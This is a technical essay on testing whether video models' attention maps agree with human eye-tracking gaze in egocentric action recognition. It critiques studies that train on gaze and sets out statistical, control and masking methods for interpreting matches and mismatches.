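A five-pixel difference between the model and the centre baseline may be chance, and treating each frame as an independent sample makes it look more certain than it is. Neighbouring frames often belong to the same fixation, frames from one clip share a kitchen layout, and all of a person's clips may share a tracker error.

Suppose there are 20 clips of 100 frames, and the distances in any two frames of a clip have a correlation of 0.5. The 2,000 frames are then worth

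2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 40

independent frames. A standard error that treats all 2,000 as independent is about seven times too small.

The remedy is to resample whole videos, or whole participants if each person appears in more than one video. For EGTEA's 32 people, it works like this:

1. In every frame, subtract the centre's distance from the model's distance. Average the differences within each clip, and then within each person.
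2. Draw 32 people at random, allowing repeats, and average their values.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the range runs from −6 to 16 pixels, the data don't show whether the model or the centre is closer to gaze. With only five participants, as in GTEA Gaze Plus, the range is unreliable, so reporting each person's result is better.

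*GazeFlow* runs its significance tests on single frames. Spacing the frames evenly through each clip helps, but they still share people and scenes, so the p-values are probably too small. That hardly matters for a gap as large as 9 versus 16 degrees, but it could matter for the differences of a tenth of a degree between versions of the network.

Sirotkina resamples viewers, and in some analyses images as well. One of her comparisons shows the effect of ignoring which viewings came from the same person. UNISAL's shuffled AUC was 0.005 higher for White viewers than for Black viewers, and the p-value was below 0.001 when she treated every viewing as independent. When she grouped the viewings by person and compared people on the same images and types of device, the difference was still 0.005, but the p-value was 0.06.

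## Asking whether closer agreement goes with better performance

If gaze marks the part of the picture that matters, a network whose attention is closer to gaze should recognise more actions. Researchers have tested this by giving a network gaze data as an extra input, or by penalising it during training when its attention map departs from gaze. Reported gains range from nothing to about ten percentage points, and it is often unclear how much of a gain depends on gaze being in the right place.

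### Gaze as an extra input

Zhang and colleagues' EGTEA network had one branch for the video and a smaller one for gaze maps, with attention blocks to combine them. It labelled 64.34% of clips correctly using the video alone, 64.89% with the gaze branch and one attention block added, and 66.12% with a second block.

The 1.8-point gain must have come from the attention blocks rather than from gaze. When the researchers replaced every gaze map with a uniform one at test time, accuracy didn't change, so the network had learned not to use the gaze branch.

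To find out why, Zhang and colleagues drew a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, for the correct action in each frame. They scaled its values from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold as a mask, and checked whether the gaze point fell inside. It did 48.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 42.0% at 0.95. They call this overlap extremely low and conclude that the network treated gaze as noise.

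Whether 48.6% is low depends on the size of the masks, which the paper doesn't report. If the masks cover 5% of the frame, random points would hit them 5% of the time, and 48.6% is strong agreement. If they cover half the frame, 48.6% is no better than chance.

The small drop in hit rate between the two thresholds is also odd. In a smooth, bell-shaped peak, the area above 95% of the maximum is only about 7% of the area above half the maximum, so the hit rate should fall steeply as the threshold rises. Perhaps the gaze points that hit the mask were very close to the peak, which would mean agreement was excellent in over 40% of frames. Another possibility is that the maps had flat tops with sharp edges, so the masks may have been large even at 0.95.

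Zhang and colleagues tested whether their maps mark useful regions by using them to weight the network's features. Accuracy rose to 95%, compared with 72.95% for their best network without this weighting. This doesn't show that the maps mark the place of the action, because they had drawn each map for the correct label, so the weighting gave the network information about that label. For example, if the network would otherwise have labelled a "cut tomato" clip "wash tomato", the map would emphasise whatever favoured "cut tomato".

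### Poor gaze data, or a model with other evidence

Zhang and colleagues blame the benchmark. They think many of its gaze points are recorded accurately but fall away from the action, because practised cooks use peripheral vision or look ahead. They recommend that future datasets include tasks of varying difficulty, record how expert each person is, and film the same person repeating an action.

The gaze data may also be fine, and the network may succeed by using other cues. The network in the overlap test also received optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, so it may have relied on the movement of the hand, where gaze rarely lands. It could also have used the background, since every EGTEA clip comes from the same kitchen.

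Outlining the object in use in a sample of frames could separate these two explanations, which the hit rate can't do because both would lower it. If gaze falls on the object in 80% of the frames and the map's peak does in only 40%, the network is relying on something else or its map is unfaithful. If the figures are reversed, the problem is in the gaze data.

A third explanation for the lack of a gain is that gaze added no new information. A network that can already find the knife and the tomato in the video doesn't benefit from gaze data showing where they are. It could ignore gaze even if its attention map overlapped perfectly with gaze. Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap on a different network from the one that ignored gaze, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily explain why that network ignored it.

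### Training attention on EGTEA gaze

*Learning Spatiotemporal Attention for Egocentric Action Recognition* (Lu, Liao and Li, 2019) uses gaze only for training. As in the network of Li and colleagues, an added attention module predicts a map that weights the video features, and training penalises differences between this map and a blurred copy of the recorded gaze.

The network labelled 68.60% of clips correctly on the first of EGTEA's three standard splits into training and test clips. The best earlier result in their comparison was 62.17%. Most of the improvement had nothing to do with gaze, as their own tests show:

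| Network, first split | Clips correct | Average over action classes |
|---|---|---|
| No attention module | 67.56% | 59.26% |
| Attention module, no gaze | 67.70% | 59.73% |
| Attention module trained on gaze | 68.60% | 60.54% |

Training on gaze added 0.9 points, or about 18 of the 2,022 test clips. If the versions trained with and without gaze gave different results on a tenth of the clips, chance would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a gain of 0.9 is weak evidence. The module trained on gaze also beat the network with no module on the other two splits, but Lu and colleagues report the version without gaze only on the first split. Other design choices mattered far more than gaze, since Zhang and colleagues' best network used no gaze and averaged 72.95% over the three splits, compared with 65.97% for Lu and colleagues' network.

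The gaze target was also very broad. Lu and colleagues set the standard deviation of the blur to half the height of the attention map, which is 3.5 cells on a 7 by 7 grid. When the cook looks at the central cell, even the corners of the target have 48% of the peak value. A network trained towards such a target learns a mild preference for one side or the middle of the frame, and can hardly learn to pick out a tomato. The maps that Lu and colleagues print for nine clips look consistent with gaze, but they give no agreement score, so their results can't show whether closer agreement went with higher accuracy.

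### The same comparison across three tasks

Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks to outline the most noticeable object in a photograph, to identify birds, and to recognise actions in the film and sports clips for which Mathe and Sminchisescu had recorded viewers' gaze.

For each task, they compared networks that learned attention without gaze, networks trained to match gaze, and networks in which the recorded gaze map replaced the attention map, even at test time. Some of the results are below. Those for the two photograph tasks are from ResNet. "Early" and "late" refer to the layer at which attention acts.

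| Task | Best attention learned without gaze | Trained on gaze | Gaze map used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects (F-measure) | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| Identifying birds (accuracy) | 55.0% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Film actions, early (mean average precision) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Film actions, late (mean average precision) | 0.717 | 0.676 | 0.711 |
| Sports actions, early (accuracy) | 83.0% | 83.0% | 91.5% |
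| Sports actions, late (accuracy) | 78.7% | 61.7% | 91.5% |

(The F-measure combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of the object that the network marked. Mean average precision summarises how well the network ranks the clips for each action.)

Lai and colleagues conclude that attention closer to human gaze improves performance in outlining objects and identifying birds, but that training on gaze adds little in action recognition.

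The evidence for the first two tasks is weaker than it looks. The object dataset excludes fixations that fell outside boxes drawn around the noticeable objects, so its gaze maps already partly showed where those objects were. For birds, training on gaze raised accuracy by 0.3 points, or three of the 982 test images. Some other networks gained slightly more, but never more than half a point over the best attention learned without gaze.

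The action results need even more care. In three of the four comparisons, the network trained on gaze has the same score, to three decimal places, as one version trained without it. This could be a coincidence or an error in the published table. The sports test set has only 47 videos, so each video counts for 2.1 percentage points, and the fall from 78.7% to 61.7% is a difference of eight videos.

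Using the gaze map directly helped in both sports comparisons, by four and six videos. This contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' result, possibly because the type of gaze differs. The sports maps pool the gaze of many viewers, whereas EGTEA has only the gaze of a single cook, who may be looking ahead.

### When the sign depends on the score

Lai and colleagues also measured how closely each network's attention matched gaze, which allows a more direct test. The table gives results for four versions of one network, VGGNet, on the bird photographs.

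| Version | Accuracy | Shuffled AUC with gaze | Information gain with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trained attention | 40.9% | 0.692 | 0.590 |
| Sigmoid attention | 42.3% | 0.687 | 0.612 |
| Softmax attention | 42.6% | 0.683 | 0.615 |
| Trained on gaze | 43.0% | 0.674 | 0.703 |

(Softmax attention has values that add up to one, while sigmoid attention gives each cell its own value between 0 and 1. Information gain measures how much better a map predicts gaze than a baseline map does. Higher is better for every score.)

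As accuracy rises down the table, information gain rises and shuffled AUC falls, so whether closer agreement goes with better or worse performance in these four networks depends on the score. With ResNet, shuffled AUC again ranks the four versions in the reverse order of accuracy. With AlexNet, an older and weaker network, both scores rank its four versions in the same order as accuracy.

The differences in accuracy are small, so none of these rankings is reliable. The rankings also don't support the conclusion that the networks that match gaze most closely identify birds best. Similarly, when Stefani and colleagues tested a frozen transformer on X-rays, its similarity to gaze rose while its accuracy fell.

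Lai and colleagues also found that AlexNet and VGGNet were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the bird photographs when they used human gaze. Gaze gave ResNet no such protection. The changes altered its answer in 76.1% of cases with sigmoid attention, 77.1% when the gaze map replaced attention and 78.8% after training on gaze.

### Larger gains in recent models

Newer work on models that generate text or control robots reports much larger gains. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang trained five vision-language models to describe what a camera wearer was doing and what would happen in the next two seconds. They used about 33 hours of Ego4D video, sampled at one frame per second, with reference descriptions written by GPT-4V. They scored each model's description from 0 to 1 by how similar its meaning was to the reference.

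Training on gaze raised all five models' scores for current activities by 0.049 to 0.069. For future events, the gains were 0.089 to 0.105. All five models also did better on EGTEA without further training, by 0.028 to 0.061 for current activities. Top-10 overlap with gaze rose from 42% to 68%.

In one useful check, Pani and Yang kept the attention block they had added to OpenFlamingo but switched off the gaze penalty. The model's score for future events was 0.632, compared with 0.653 for the original model and 0.751 with the penalty, so the block alone doesn't explain the gain. In another, a person who didn't know which model had written each description found invented objects or actions in 41 of 200 descriptions from the original model and 28 of 200 from the one trained on gaze. That difference is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

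OpenFlamingo scored 0.621 when the training target came from a single gaze point per frame, and 0.651 with a wider blur, neither better than without gaze. It scored 0.751 when the target combined six gaze points from the last 200 milliseconds. Points from one fixation are close together, so in most frames the two kinds of target should have been in nearly the same place. The higher score is therefore hard to explain if the location of gaze is what helps.

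Pani and Yang attribute the improvement to the greater variety of gaze points over time and the removal of points that were no longer visible. Single points recorded during saccades would also hurt performance somewhat. But even without the visibility check, the combined target gave 0.730. Such a large jump suggests that the target's shape, or some other detail of training, matters as well as the target's location.

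In their 2026 robot study, Pani and Yang applied a similar penalty to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. On four sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8% for one such model, Pi-0, and from 68.5% to 74.2% for another, OpenVLA. On a real robot, success rates on three tasks rose by 8 to 12 percentage points after 40,000 training steps.

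The gains were uneven. In one set of ten simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up an object from a different location each time. Average success rose by 9.6 points, but more than half of that came from the task with the object next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success fell by 8.7 points when the object was on the cookie box and by 6.7 points when it was in the drawer.

Because this study used predicted gaze, its gains don't show directly that human gaze marks useful places. Pani and Yang compared the predictions with the recorded gaze of people watching the simulations. Of the regions that ranked in the top 32 for either predicted or recorded gaze, 68.6% ranked in the top 32 for both. This overlap supports the predictions well, although a shared preference for the middle of the picture could account for some of it.

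Their most informative experiment varied the strength of the gaze penalty:

| Strength of the penalty | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 41.6% |

A stronger penalty should bring attention closer to gaze, but the robot's success peaked at the weakest setting and then collapsed. *Gaze-VLM* reports a smaller drop, from 0.751 to 0.735, in OpenFlamingo's score for future events when the penalty was ten times stronger. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as loose guidance. These results mean that closer agreement can't be assumed to improve performance. The collapse doesn't prove that looking where people look is harmful, though, because a very strong penalty also overwhelms the signal that teaches the robot its task.

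### The missing control

A gaze penalty trains a network to attend where people looked in each clip. It also trains the network to concentrate its attention on one region, usually near the middle of the frame because of centre bias. Concentrating attention or keeping it central could improve performance without any information about the particular clip. For example, concentrated attention might stop the network from memorising the backgrounds of its training videos.

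To separate these effects, the researcher has to train the network again with the wrong gaze. One control uses gaze from an unrelated clip, and another uses a fixed blob at the average gaze position. The blur, the strength of the penalty and everything else stay the same. Here is an invented example:

| Training target for attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| Fixed blob at the average gaze position | 73.0% |
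| Gaze from unrelated clips | 73.2% |
| Recorded gaze from the same clip | 74.0% |

Of the four-point difference between the first and last rows, only 0.8 points depend on using gaze from the right clip. Reporting only those two rows would make the whole difference appear to come from gaze. Each network should also be trained several times from different random starting weights, because these alone could easily produce a difference of 0.8 points.

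The main experiments by Lu and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and Pani and Yang include neither control. Lai and colleagues used shuffled AUC, but that corrects the measurement for centre bias without changing the training. Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a control when they substituted a uniform map at test time, and the apparent benefit of gaze disappeared.

The control matters most for Lu and colleagues, because their target was so broad that a fixed central blob would often have been nearly the same. It matters less for *Gaze-VLM*, where the gain was ten points rather than 0.9, but the control is still necessary there because the result with single gaze points is puzzling.

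### Why a training target cannot also be the test

Even if a network passes all these controls and does benefit from gaze, its agreement with gaze is not independent evidence of how it recognises actions. The penalty would have drawn the map towards the tomato whether or not the network needed the tomato to recognise the action.

A network can satisfy the penalty and still rely on other regions. In Lu and colleagues' design, the attention map multiplies the features. Suppose the map gives the tomato a weight of 1 and the tap a weight of 0.5. If the network learns to respond twice as strongly to taps, a feature of 10 at the tap becomes 5 after weighting, the same as a feature of 5 on the tomato. The map still peaks on the tomato, as the penalty requires, but the tap contributes just as much to the answer.

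The rise in overlap in *Gaze-VLM* therefore shows only that the penalty worked. Testing on new people and new videos doesn't make the overlap an independent check, because the network has learned to attend where people generally look, and this carries over to the new data.

Less obvious uses of gaze cause the same problem, such as keeping whichever of ten networks agrees most with gaze, stopping training when agreement is highest, or starting from a network that someone else trained on gaze.

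A useful check is to compare gaze with a map that the penalty didn't target, such as an occlusion map. If the occlusion map also peaks on the tomato, the gaze training probably changed what the network uses and not just its attention weights. This check is only partial, because the penalty can still influence the occlusion map indirectly. The best evidence comes from a reference made without gaze data, such as outlines of the object in use.

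### From many models to one clip

Even a strong correlation across independently trained models would be weak evidence about an individual clip. More accurate networks may be better at everything, including finding objects, without their agreement with gaze causing their accuracy.

Suppose Model A labels 60 of 100 clips correctly and its peak is near gaze in 50, while Model B labels 80 correctly and its peak is near gaze in 70. Across the two models, agreement and accuracy rise together. Now suppose Model B is right on 56 of the 70 clips where its peak is near gaze and on 24 of the 30 where it isn't. That is 80% in both cases, so knowing that Model B's peak matches gaze on a clip doesn't help predict whether its label is correct.

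Lai and colleagues' figures are similar. They split their action recognition scores by whether the network labelled the clip correctly. They describe these scores as measuring the similarity between the maps, but the numbers closely follow their overall scores for agreement with gaze, so they probably measure that agreement instead. For one network on the film clips, the shuffled AUC was 0.680 when the label was right and 0.676 when it was wrong. For another on the sports videos, it was 0.720 when the label was right and 0.760 when it was wrong, although that network mislabelled only ten videos.

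A network can label a clip correctly and mark a region that closely matches where people looked, yet not have used that region to choose the label. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to mask the region in that clip and see whether the label changes.

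## Finding out what a match or a mismatch means

The distance to peak is evidence for or against a model only if the model should rely on what people look at, which is the third assumption of a gaze check. Stefani and colleagues assume this when they treat eye-tracking data as ground truth, but it is reasonable for only some actions.

### Why a model should rely on what people look at

The area around the gaze point contains much of what a model needs to describe an activity. Stoiber and Lassen took 138 clips of activities such as making sushi, repairing a bike and playing soccer. They cut out a square covering about 10% of each frame. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote step-by-step descriptions from the squares alone. Two other AI models scored each description from 0 to 100 on how completely it covered the one Gemini had written from full frames.

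| Square centred on | Rated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the frame | 53.8 | 68.0 |
| Recorded gaze | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| Predicted gaze | 71.4 | 80.5 |

Squares centred on gaze did clearly better than those in the middle of the frame, although the gap was small for soccer. Predicted gaze did as well as recorded gaze, even though the predictions were off by roughly 120 pixels on average, because the square extends 224 pixels in each direction and usually contained the right area. The study therefore supports using the general area around gaze, but not the exact point. It also doesn't show which part of a full frame Gemini uses.

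The other argument for the assumption is that models relying on the background can fail when the background changes. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used videos that place a person doing one action in the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. A standard video classifier, choosing among 400 actions, named the person's action in 11.7% of these videos and the action that matched the background in 26.2%. People pasted into a scene look odd, which may partly explain the low accuracy, but it doesn't explain why so many wrong answers matched the background.

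The effect was strongest for distinctive backgrounds. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, labeled 89% of the videos with a weather forecast's background "presenting weather forecast". It never labeled a background from a clarinet video "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many places. According to *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025), models that rely on backgrounds and objects instead of movement often do worse in real-world use.

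### Why a good model may rely on something else

People see sharply only within a few degrees of the centre of their view. To compensate, they move their gaze about three times a second, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues note. A typical network processes every part of the frame at the same resolution, so it can use the tomato, the forearm and the tap at once. Gaze shows what a person needed to see sharply, which may be only a small part of what a network can use.

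Gaze also misses some of the information people use, including what they remember or see in peripheral vision. A cook who took a tomato out of the fridge a minute ago doesn't have to look at it again to know what it is. A network that receives only a two-second clip has no such memory, so it may need evidence from places the cook no longer looks at.

Context can be good evidence too. When Zhou and colleagues gave their video classifier only the outlined person, its accuracy on ordinary videos of 50 actions fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Some of this loss probably came from removing the objects people were using, not just the room. In videos with swapped backgrounds, where the background was misleading, the same change cut the share of answers that matched the background from 23.4% to 2.1%.

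The third assumption is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a good model should usually do worse when the object being acted on disappears from the video. This can be true even if the model's map doesn't peak on that object.

### Three claims that need different tests

A model that attends to where people look does not necessarily use the right evidence or work in other settings. Each of these three claims can be true when the others are false, but researchers can easily go from claiming one to claiming the next.

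To show that a model attends to the places where people look, a researcher needs a distance to peak that is small and also smaller than the distances for two baselines, the centre of the frame and gaze from unrelated clips. This result would show that the two sets of positions are close, but it would not show why the model chose its answer.

Showing that a model uses the right evidence requires a test that removes that evidence, because people and models can look at the same place and use different things there. *ALBAR* (2025) describes a model that chose the wrong action, probably because of a baseball uniform. Viewers would look at the person wearing the uniform too, so a gaze check could easily show a match. A model can also find the right object and misread what is happening to it. The network of Li and colleagues correctly identified a condiment container in one clip but confused "take"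 with "open".

Testing whether a model will work elsewhere requires unfamiliar videos, such as ones with other kitchens, unusual backgrounds or people miming actions without the objects. A model can get worse on familiar videos while improving on unfamiliar ones. When Zhou and colleagues added videos with swapped backgrounds to the training data, their classifier's accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, but it named the person's action more often in the swapped test videos (14.7%, up from 9.6%) and did better on mimed actions (10.2%, up from 6.9%). Both of these accuracies are still very low, so the extra training reduced the problem without solving it.

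### Masking the gazed region and the peak

A masking test can show whether the model depends on the place people looked at, the place its map marks, or neither.

1. Choose clips in which the gaze point and the peak are far enough apart that their masks won't overlap. Correct the gaze for its lead over the hand before doing this.
2. Choose a mask size. In a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, a square 120 pixels wide covers 4.7% of the picture. At 60 centimetres from the camera, it can hide a tomato without covering a bowl ten centimetres away.
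3. Choose a control region of the same size that overlaps neither of the others. It should be about as far from the centre and contain an object that isn't in use, because covering bare worktop is too easy a comparison.
4. Run the model on the full frames, then with each region masked in turn. The mask must follow its region through the whole clip.
5. Repeat the test with everything hidden except one region.

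Using several control regions and averaging the results is better than using one, since a single region may happen to contain something useful.

Here is an invented example:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full frames | 70% |
| Gazed region masked | 66% |
| Peak masked | 45% |
| Control region masked | 68% |
| Only the gazed region | 48% |
| Only the peak region | 52% |
| Only the control region | 11% |

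Masking the control region lowers the score by two points, which is roughly the effect of having any mask in the picture. Masking the map's peak lowers it by 25 points, 23 more than the control, so the map has correctly marked a place the model depends on. Masking the gazed region lowers it by only two points more than the control.

If the model is right under one of these two masks and wrong under the other in a tenth of the clips, a two-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence of a real effect with 1,000 clips and could easily be chance with 200.

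The reveal test shows that the model can recognise many actions from the gazed region alone. It gets 48% right from that region, compared with 11% from the control, but it rarely needs the region while the peak region is visible. If it had got only 13% right from the gazed region, the better conclusion would be that it had learned almost nothing from that region.

It also helps to mask both regions at once. If accuracy fell to 12%, the two regions together would hold nearly all the evidence the model can use. If it stayed at 40%, the model would have a third source of evidence, perhaps camera movement or the look of the kitchen.

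When gaze and the peak coincide, one mask covers both, so the only comparison is with the control. A match means little if masking the shared region lowers accuracy no more than masking the control region does. The researcher should also count the clips in which a mask turns a wrong answer into a right one. A drop in accuracy from 70% to 66% could mean that four clips in every hundred became wrong, or that ten became wrong and six became right. The second pattern would suggest that the region often misleads the model.

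### What people and models need to see

In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) ran a large reveal test without recording gaze. They repeatedly cut 36 egocentric kitchen clips into smaller, overlapping quarters, and more than 4,000 people typed what action they saw. The researchers stopped cutting when at least half of the viewers recognised the action in a crop but fewer than half recognised it in each of that crop's quarters.

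When people saw only a quarter of one of these smallest recognisable crops, their accuracy fell by an average of 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The confidence of the video model Side4Video changed much less, ranging from a 19-point fall for "turn on" to a 2-point rise for "close". Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that people rely on a few critical details, especially the hand and the object, whereas the model relies more on context.

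The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards it. The researchers chose the crops at the point where people began to fail, which guaranteed a large drop for people but not for the model. The model's confidence was also low for some of the starting crops, so it had little room to fall. It would be fairer to also find the smallest crops the model recognises and check whether people's accuracy drops when those are cut further.

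The same study shows that evidence doesn't always have a location. The researchers divided each of the 474 smallest recognisable crops into five blocks of time and shuffled the blocks. Most viewers could no longer recognise the action in 345 of them. Many of these crops were probably only just recognisable before shuffling, so almost any disturbance might have left fewer than half of viewers able to recognise the action. Still, the order of events clearly matters for actions such as "open" and "close", and a distance to peak can't measure whether a model uses that order.

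### When the mask itself causes the error

Masked frames are unlike the training videos, so a black square can lower accuracy wherever it is, as black patches did on the breast scans. The control mask accounts for only some of this effect, because a square over a busy part of the picture creates different edges from a square over a plain part.

The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides. If the researcher blacks out a knife along its exact edges, a knife-shaped hole remains. Covering the knife with a plain rectangle avoids this.

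Blurring the region looks more natural, but a blurred tomato is still a red blob on a chopping board, and the network may recognise it. A weak blur therefore makes a region seem less important than it is. Inpainting uses software to replace the region with a plausible background. It removes the object more completely and leaves no obvious patch, but the result can still be strange, such as a hand slicing nothing, and it may add something that wasn't in the original image.

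In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to remove either the hands or the object in use from kitchen videos, and checked whether the inpainting itself caused errors. Their own model's accuracy fell from 26.9% to 19.5% without the hands and to 19.2% without the object, but only to 26.1% when they inpainted part of the background instead. Adding blur or distortion to the areas where the hands or object had been changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Most of the drop therefore came from the missing hands or objects.

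They also tested other models and 18 people, giving everyone the name of the object and asking for the verb:

| | Original video | Object removed | Hands removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.6% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.9% | 21.0% | 24.3% |
| EgoVideo | 22.9% | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Helping Hands | 23.8% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| LaViLa | 18.5% | 12.7% | 10.3% |

People chose from ten verbs and the models from a much longer list, so only the pattern of their accuracy drops is comparable. People, LLaVA-Video-7B and EgoVideo lost more accuracy when the object disappeared than when the hands did. Helping Hands and LaViLa, which learned only from egocentric video, lost more when the hands disappeared.

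This matters for a gaze check because cooks rarely look at their hands. A model like LaViLa might do badly on the check because it relies on hand movement, which is good evidence of cutting or stirring, or because it relies on how hands usually look during an action, which is weaker evidence. Tateno and colleagues suspect it relies on how the hands look, but removing the hands removes both their movement and their appearance, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

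Another way to make masks less disruptive is to train the network on randomly masked videos first, so that masks are familiar. But this also trains the network to work with missing evidence, so the researcher would be testing a different network from the one they wanted to understand.

### Are the places people look at the most useful ones?

If people look at the most informative places, a map that predicts gaze well should also be good at choosing what to show a classifier. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*. They revealed up to ten 48-pixel squares of each picture, one at a time, starting at the peak of a DINO transformer's attention map and moving to the next-highest places. A classifier labelled the picture after each square was revealed.

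For comparison, Dallain and colleagues chose the squares using the gaze predictor UNISAL and an older model based on visual contrast. On 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, accuracy was around 5% higher with DINO's choices than with either alternative, at every stage. Yet according to earlier research they cite, UNISAL predicts human gaze better than DINO's attention does, so the map closer to human gaze led to lower accuracy.

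This test favoured DINO in two ways. DINO's squares overlapped less than UNISAL's, so they revealed more of the picture, and the classifier used DINO's features. A second experiment removed both advantages by giving a separate network, ResNet-50, just one square covering 2.1% of the picture. DINO's square again gave the highest accuracy, followed by UNISAL's, a square in the centre, the older model's square and a random square.

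DINO still had the advantage of having learned from ImageNet photographs, whereas the version of UNISAL used in the study had learned about gaze from videos. Dallain and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor trained on people's gaze at ImageNet pictures might do as well as DINO. The study also used predicted gaze and tested object naming in still images. It is moderate evidence against assuming that the place people look at is the best place for a model to look.

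Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked whether a network learns better from the places people look at. Their networks learned without labels from the Ego4D crops around mostly predicted gaze. The crops were 224 pixels wide, from frames 540 pixels wide. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each finished network's features to test what it had learned. These are the average accuracies for ResNet-50:

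| Trained on | Object categories | Fine distinctions, such as car models | Individual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 45.7% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| Crops from the centre | 46.6% | 37.8% | 62.8% |
| Crops around predicted gaze | 46.9% | 38.4% | 67.0% |

The networks trained on crops also learned to treat frames up to three seconds apart as similar, which the full-frame network did not. The difference between the first two rows therefore reflects both the cropping and this change in training. Only the difference between centre crops and gaze crops shows the value of gaze, and it is small except for recognising individual objects, where it is 4.2 points. For a vision transformer, the same three differences were 0.2, 0.0 and 1.0 points. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the benefit of gaze as weak.

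Training on gaze crops lowered the transformer's accuracy at recognising 365 kinds of scene from 44.5% to 39.8%, but hardly changed ResNet-50's. In another test, networks trained on medium-sized crops did better when the background was missing and worse when the main object was missing. Training on these crops had made the networks rely more on the object and less on its surroundings.

Neither study tested action recognition, but together they suggest that gaze is a better guide to the evidence when an action depends on an object, as "cut tomato" does, than when people recognise the action partly from where it happens.

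### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

Checking the gaze data first makes sense because it doesn't require running the model. In the invented example, masking the peak hurt the model's performance far more than masking the control, so an unfaithful map is an unlikely cause of the mismatch. If the gaze data are also sound, the model is probably using either legitimate context or a shortcut.

In the original videos, a model that relies on the background can look the same as one that relies on the action. Suppose a kitchen has a window above the chopping board, and the model has learned to answer "cut" whenever the window is in view. The model's attention peaks on the window, and masking the window lowers accuracy, just as masking the cook's forearm would if the peak were there. In a kitchen with the window above the sink, however, the model would start to label washing as cutting. Accuracy could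 also fall in a new kitchen because the lighting and objects are different, so the researcher has to check whether the model wrongly answers "cut" when the window is in view.

A mismatch can have several causes at once, so a researcher who finds one should correct it and measure the distance again before attributing the remaining distance to the model.

| Likely cause | How it shows | Test that separates it from the others |
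|---|---|---|
| Timing | The peak is on the object in use, but gaze has moved to the next one | Shift the gaze in time: its distance from the annotated object falls sharply at some shift |
| Tracker error | Gaze misses in the same direction throughout a session | Check gaze when the target is known, such as a recipe being read: the same offset appears, and no time shift removes it |
| Unfaithful map | Different map methods put the peak in different places | Mask the peak, then show it alone: neither result differs much from the control region's |
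| Legitimate context | Gaze is on the object in use, and the peak is on something else connected with the action, such as a forearm or a running tap | Mask the peak in videos from new settings: accuracy before masking holds up, and the mask still causes a large drop |
| Shortcut | The peak is on something that only happens to accompany the action, such as a window or a uniform | Use videos in which that thing appears with a different action: the model's wrong answers follow it |
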